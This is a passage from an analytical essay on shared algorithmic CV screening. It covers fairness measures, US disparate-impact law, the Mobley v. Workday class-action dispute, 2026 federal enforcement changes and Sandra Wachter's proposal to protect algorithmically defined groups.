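With 200 jobs, 800 of the 1,000 applicants go unhired no matter how the employers choose. Each employer fails to hire 96% of applicants, so independent decisions would leave about 815 people without a job. The observed number is slightly lower because nobody can take two jobs. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio clearly distinguished the markets at the screening stage, but it does not distinguish them at the hiring stage.

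Comparisons between equally good applicants still register the harm. Under the penalised list, a good applicant with a one-column layout has a 50% chance of a job, while an equally good applicant with a two-column layout has no chance. Under separate judgements, each has a chance of about 39%. Individual fairness and equality of chances register this difference, and so does subgroup fairness if the subgroups include layout. Which measure an auditor should use therefore depends partly on the moral dispute over what the harm is. If the harm is that more people never reach a human reader, she should count those people at the screening stage. If only jobs matter, counting the people who miss out won't detect the harm, and she has to compare people who deserved the same result.

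Counting the people who get no job becomes informative again over several years. If the employers fill 200 one-year jobs every year and the penalised list never changes, 600 people get none of the 2,000 jobs over ten years. If the employers hire by lottery each year, about 107 people get none. However, 520 of the 600 would not have been good at the job, so this count has the same weakness as the ratio.

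### What balanced totals leave out

One criticism of comparing groups is that it draws attention away from other complaints. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A vendor that must publish those numbers has a reason to improve them, and Harver cited its audit when it called its tools fair. An applicant whose problem is the layout of her CV has no such number to cite. To have her complaint considered, she has to find a protected group that shares her problem. Kyle Behm could do this, but most people with two-column CVs could not.

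Even when she finds one, the vendor may correct the group's pass rate without removing the penalty. In the uneven version of the bookkeepers' case, 150 women and 50 men had two-column CVs, and 175 women and 225 men passed. If the vendor passed 25 more women with single-column CVs and 25 fewer men, the impact ratio would be 1.0, but all 200 people with two-column CVs would still fail everywhere, including the 150 women whose rejections had caused the gap.

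This argument supports measuring more things, but it gives no reason to stop comparing groups. An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who would have done well. Prejudice against a racial group also tends to recur at many employers even when they share no software, so members of that group are among the people most likely to be rejected everywhere.

The Trump administration makes a different criticism, that comparing groups leads employers to discriminate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, set out this view in a June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Its main example is a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit. In the office's view, even a neutral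 change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, the vendor who swaps 25 men for 25 women would be discriminating intentionally. Removing the layout penalty because layout is irrelevant to bookkeeping would be easier to defend, since that reason doesn't involve any group.

### A protected group comes first

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, allows claims even when nobody intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel describes a three-step test. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve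 the employer equally well with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

A disparate impact claim against the layout penalty fails at the first step because the penalty falls evenly across groups, however arbitrary it is and however many employers apply it. The Supreme Court's founding decision on disparate impact, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), condemned "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", but only where they discriminate on racial or other forbidden grounds. In American law, arbitrariness can defeat an employer's defence once someone has shown a gap between groups, but it is not grounds for a claim by itself.

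A legal challenge to the uneven penalty is stronger, because the penalty disadvantages women, has no connection to bookkeeping that the employer can show, and could be dropped without any loss. The challenge might even survive the 2026 opinion, which would narrow the law a great deal. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and would leave only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" open to challenge. A penalty for page layout is a very clear example of such a practice.

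The applicant still has to identify the penalty and prove that it caused the gap, which is hard when the vendor's model is secret. If she can only challenge the software as a whole, the employer can reply that the list predicts performance better than chance, without addressing the penalty itself. The office also regards disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, and there is none behind an accidental pattern in old CVs. A court that accepted this view might dismiss her claim even though the penalty is arbitrary.

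Title VII also holds each employer responsible only for its own selections, so an applicant rejected by five employers cannot claim the combined rejections as her injury. The law has no equivalent of Bommasani and colleagues' ratio.

### One policy or thousands of decisions

The Supreme Court has partly addressed the problem of balanced totals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could compete for promotion to supervisor. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%), and argued that Black candidates had done better overall. The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that those who failed the test had lost their chance to compete,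 however others of their race had fared.

An employer whose screening rejects too many women therefore cannot excuse it by favouring the women who get through. *Teal* is less certain to help the 150 women in the rebalanced bookkeepers' case. The Connecticut test was a separate step with its own pass mark, while the layout penalty is one part of a single score, and that score now passes equal numbers of men and women. *Teal* does not change the result for the evenly spread penalty, because the Court protected individuals only from barriers that are higher for their group.

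When decisions vary, the people they affect may be unable to challenge them in a class action, which requires a common question that one trial can answer for everybody. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue the company together over pay and promotions, which were mostly left to local managers' discretion. Five of the nine justices found no common question, because leaving managers free to decide is the opposite of imposing a uniform practice. Each woman could still sue alone, but most people cannot afford to do that over a lost promotion.

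*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a shared ranking can supply the common practice that the women at Wal-Mart lacked. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023, alleging discrimination on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action under the age-discrimination law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a June 2026 ruling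 also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that collective and to refuse to certify further nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three different features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them from different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says it only supplies the software and that the employers made every disputed decision.

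Workday is in effect denying that its customers share a ranking. The argument is serious because one vendor's clients can have different models, as many did at pymetrics. It also makes Workday's customers more like Wal-Mart's managers. The plaintiffs do not need all customers to get identical lists, but they need something common enough to be judged in one trial.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the great majority of the people who joined. The data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The company adds that the plaintiffs, by their own declarations, were rejected or ignored by the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and also by nearly 500 that had not. That last comparison proves little by itself, because people who join a lawsuit over rejection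 will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A better test is whether the same applicants failed more often, and more consistently, where a feature was on. Records of this could help separate the effect of shared software from that of weak applications, which was not possible with the pymetrics data.

These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. A ruling for the plaintiffs would let many applicants challenge one vendor's tools together, but only for discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, so it would not help applicants ranked low because of their page layout. Bias against a group would then be easier to challenge in shared software than in the separate decisions of thousands of managers.

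### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop it in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the EEOC's decision to end investigations based on the theory. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, objected and pointed to the growing use of AI in employment decisions. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department for the opinion it issued in June.

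The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. An earlier government agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying that the plan would not alter how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

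The commission also voted 2–1 that day to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. It had collected these figures since 1966, and investigators often began with them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Lucas says the agency can still subpoena such data in an investigation. Kotagal told the meeting that discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show who kept failing the same screening, but investigators could use them to identify employers that hired suspiciously few people from some group.

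None of this repeals the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises employers to expect court challenges to disparate impact that use the June opinion's arguments. The Office of Legal Counsel explicitly declined to address age discrimination, so the opinion does not directly affect the largest part of the Mobley case. Enforcement now depends mainly on private lawsuits, so it matters more whether thousands of applicants can sue together.

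### Protecting groups that algorithms create

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has proposed extending the law to people whom existing categories leave out. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she observes that algorithms sort people into groups that need not match race, sex or any other protected trait. Some of these groups have ordinary names, such as dog owners, while others are defined by a pattern of clicks or mouse movements that has no name. Discrimination law traditionally gives special protection to traits that people cannot change or should not have to change. Wachter argues that an algorithmic group can be just as inescapable in practice, because its members do not know it exists, cannot tell what would get them out of it, and may face shifting boundaries.

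Page layout fits this account. It is not immutable in the ordinary sense, since anyone can reformat a CV in ten minutes, but an applicant who doesn't know that her layout is getting her rejected will keep sending the same file. Under Wachter's proposal, the legal test would be whether people have some control over the criteria that decide their prospects and can still pursue important goals. She thinks good criteria should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. The two-column penalty fails at least the transparency and empirical coherence requirements, and the applicant would not need to show that it hurts women or any racial group.

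One objection to Wachter's proposal is that every selection rule creates a group, the people it rejects. If the law protected all such groups, no employer could choose anyone, which is the legal version of Kearns's problem. Wachter can answer that she is judging the criteria, and that many would pass. But her proposal then comes close to a duty to use sensible criteria, and Creel and Hellman deny that a single employer owes applicants that duty. Anyone who accepts their argument about the shoelace manager needs another reason to make his rule illegal.

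Courts might also take the whole list of protected traits less seriously if it included page layout. The law protects race and sex partly because exclusion on those grounds has a long history and affects people's treatment far beyond the job market. Applicants would find such protection hard to enforce, because people who share an unnamed trait cannot find one another, and some of these groups may vanish when the vendor next updates its model. A regulator with access to the software would be better placed to act.

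Wachter's test is both too broad and too narrow for shared rankings. It would apply to an obscure criterion at one small firm whose rejected applicants can easily go elsewhere. But a transparent, stable and predictive criterion could pass the test while shutting the same people out of most jobs, and Creel and Hellman think such exclusion also needs a justification. A narrower law might apply only when a criterion is used for a large share of the openings in an occupation. Regulators would then need to know which employers use the same tools, which vendors seldom tell them at present.
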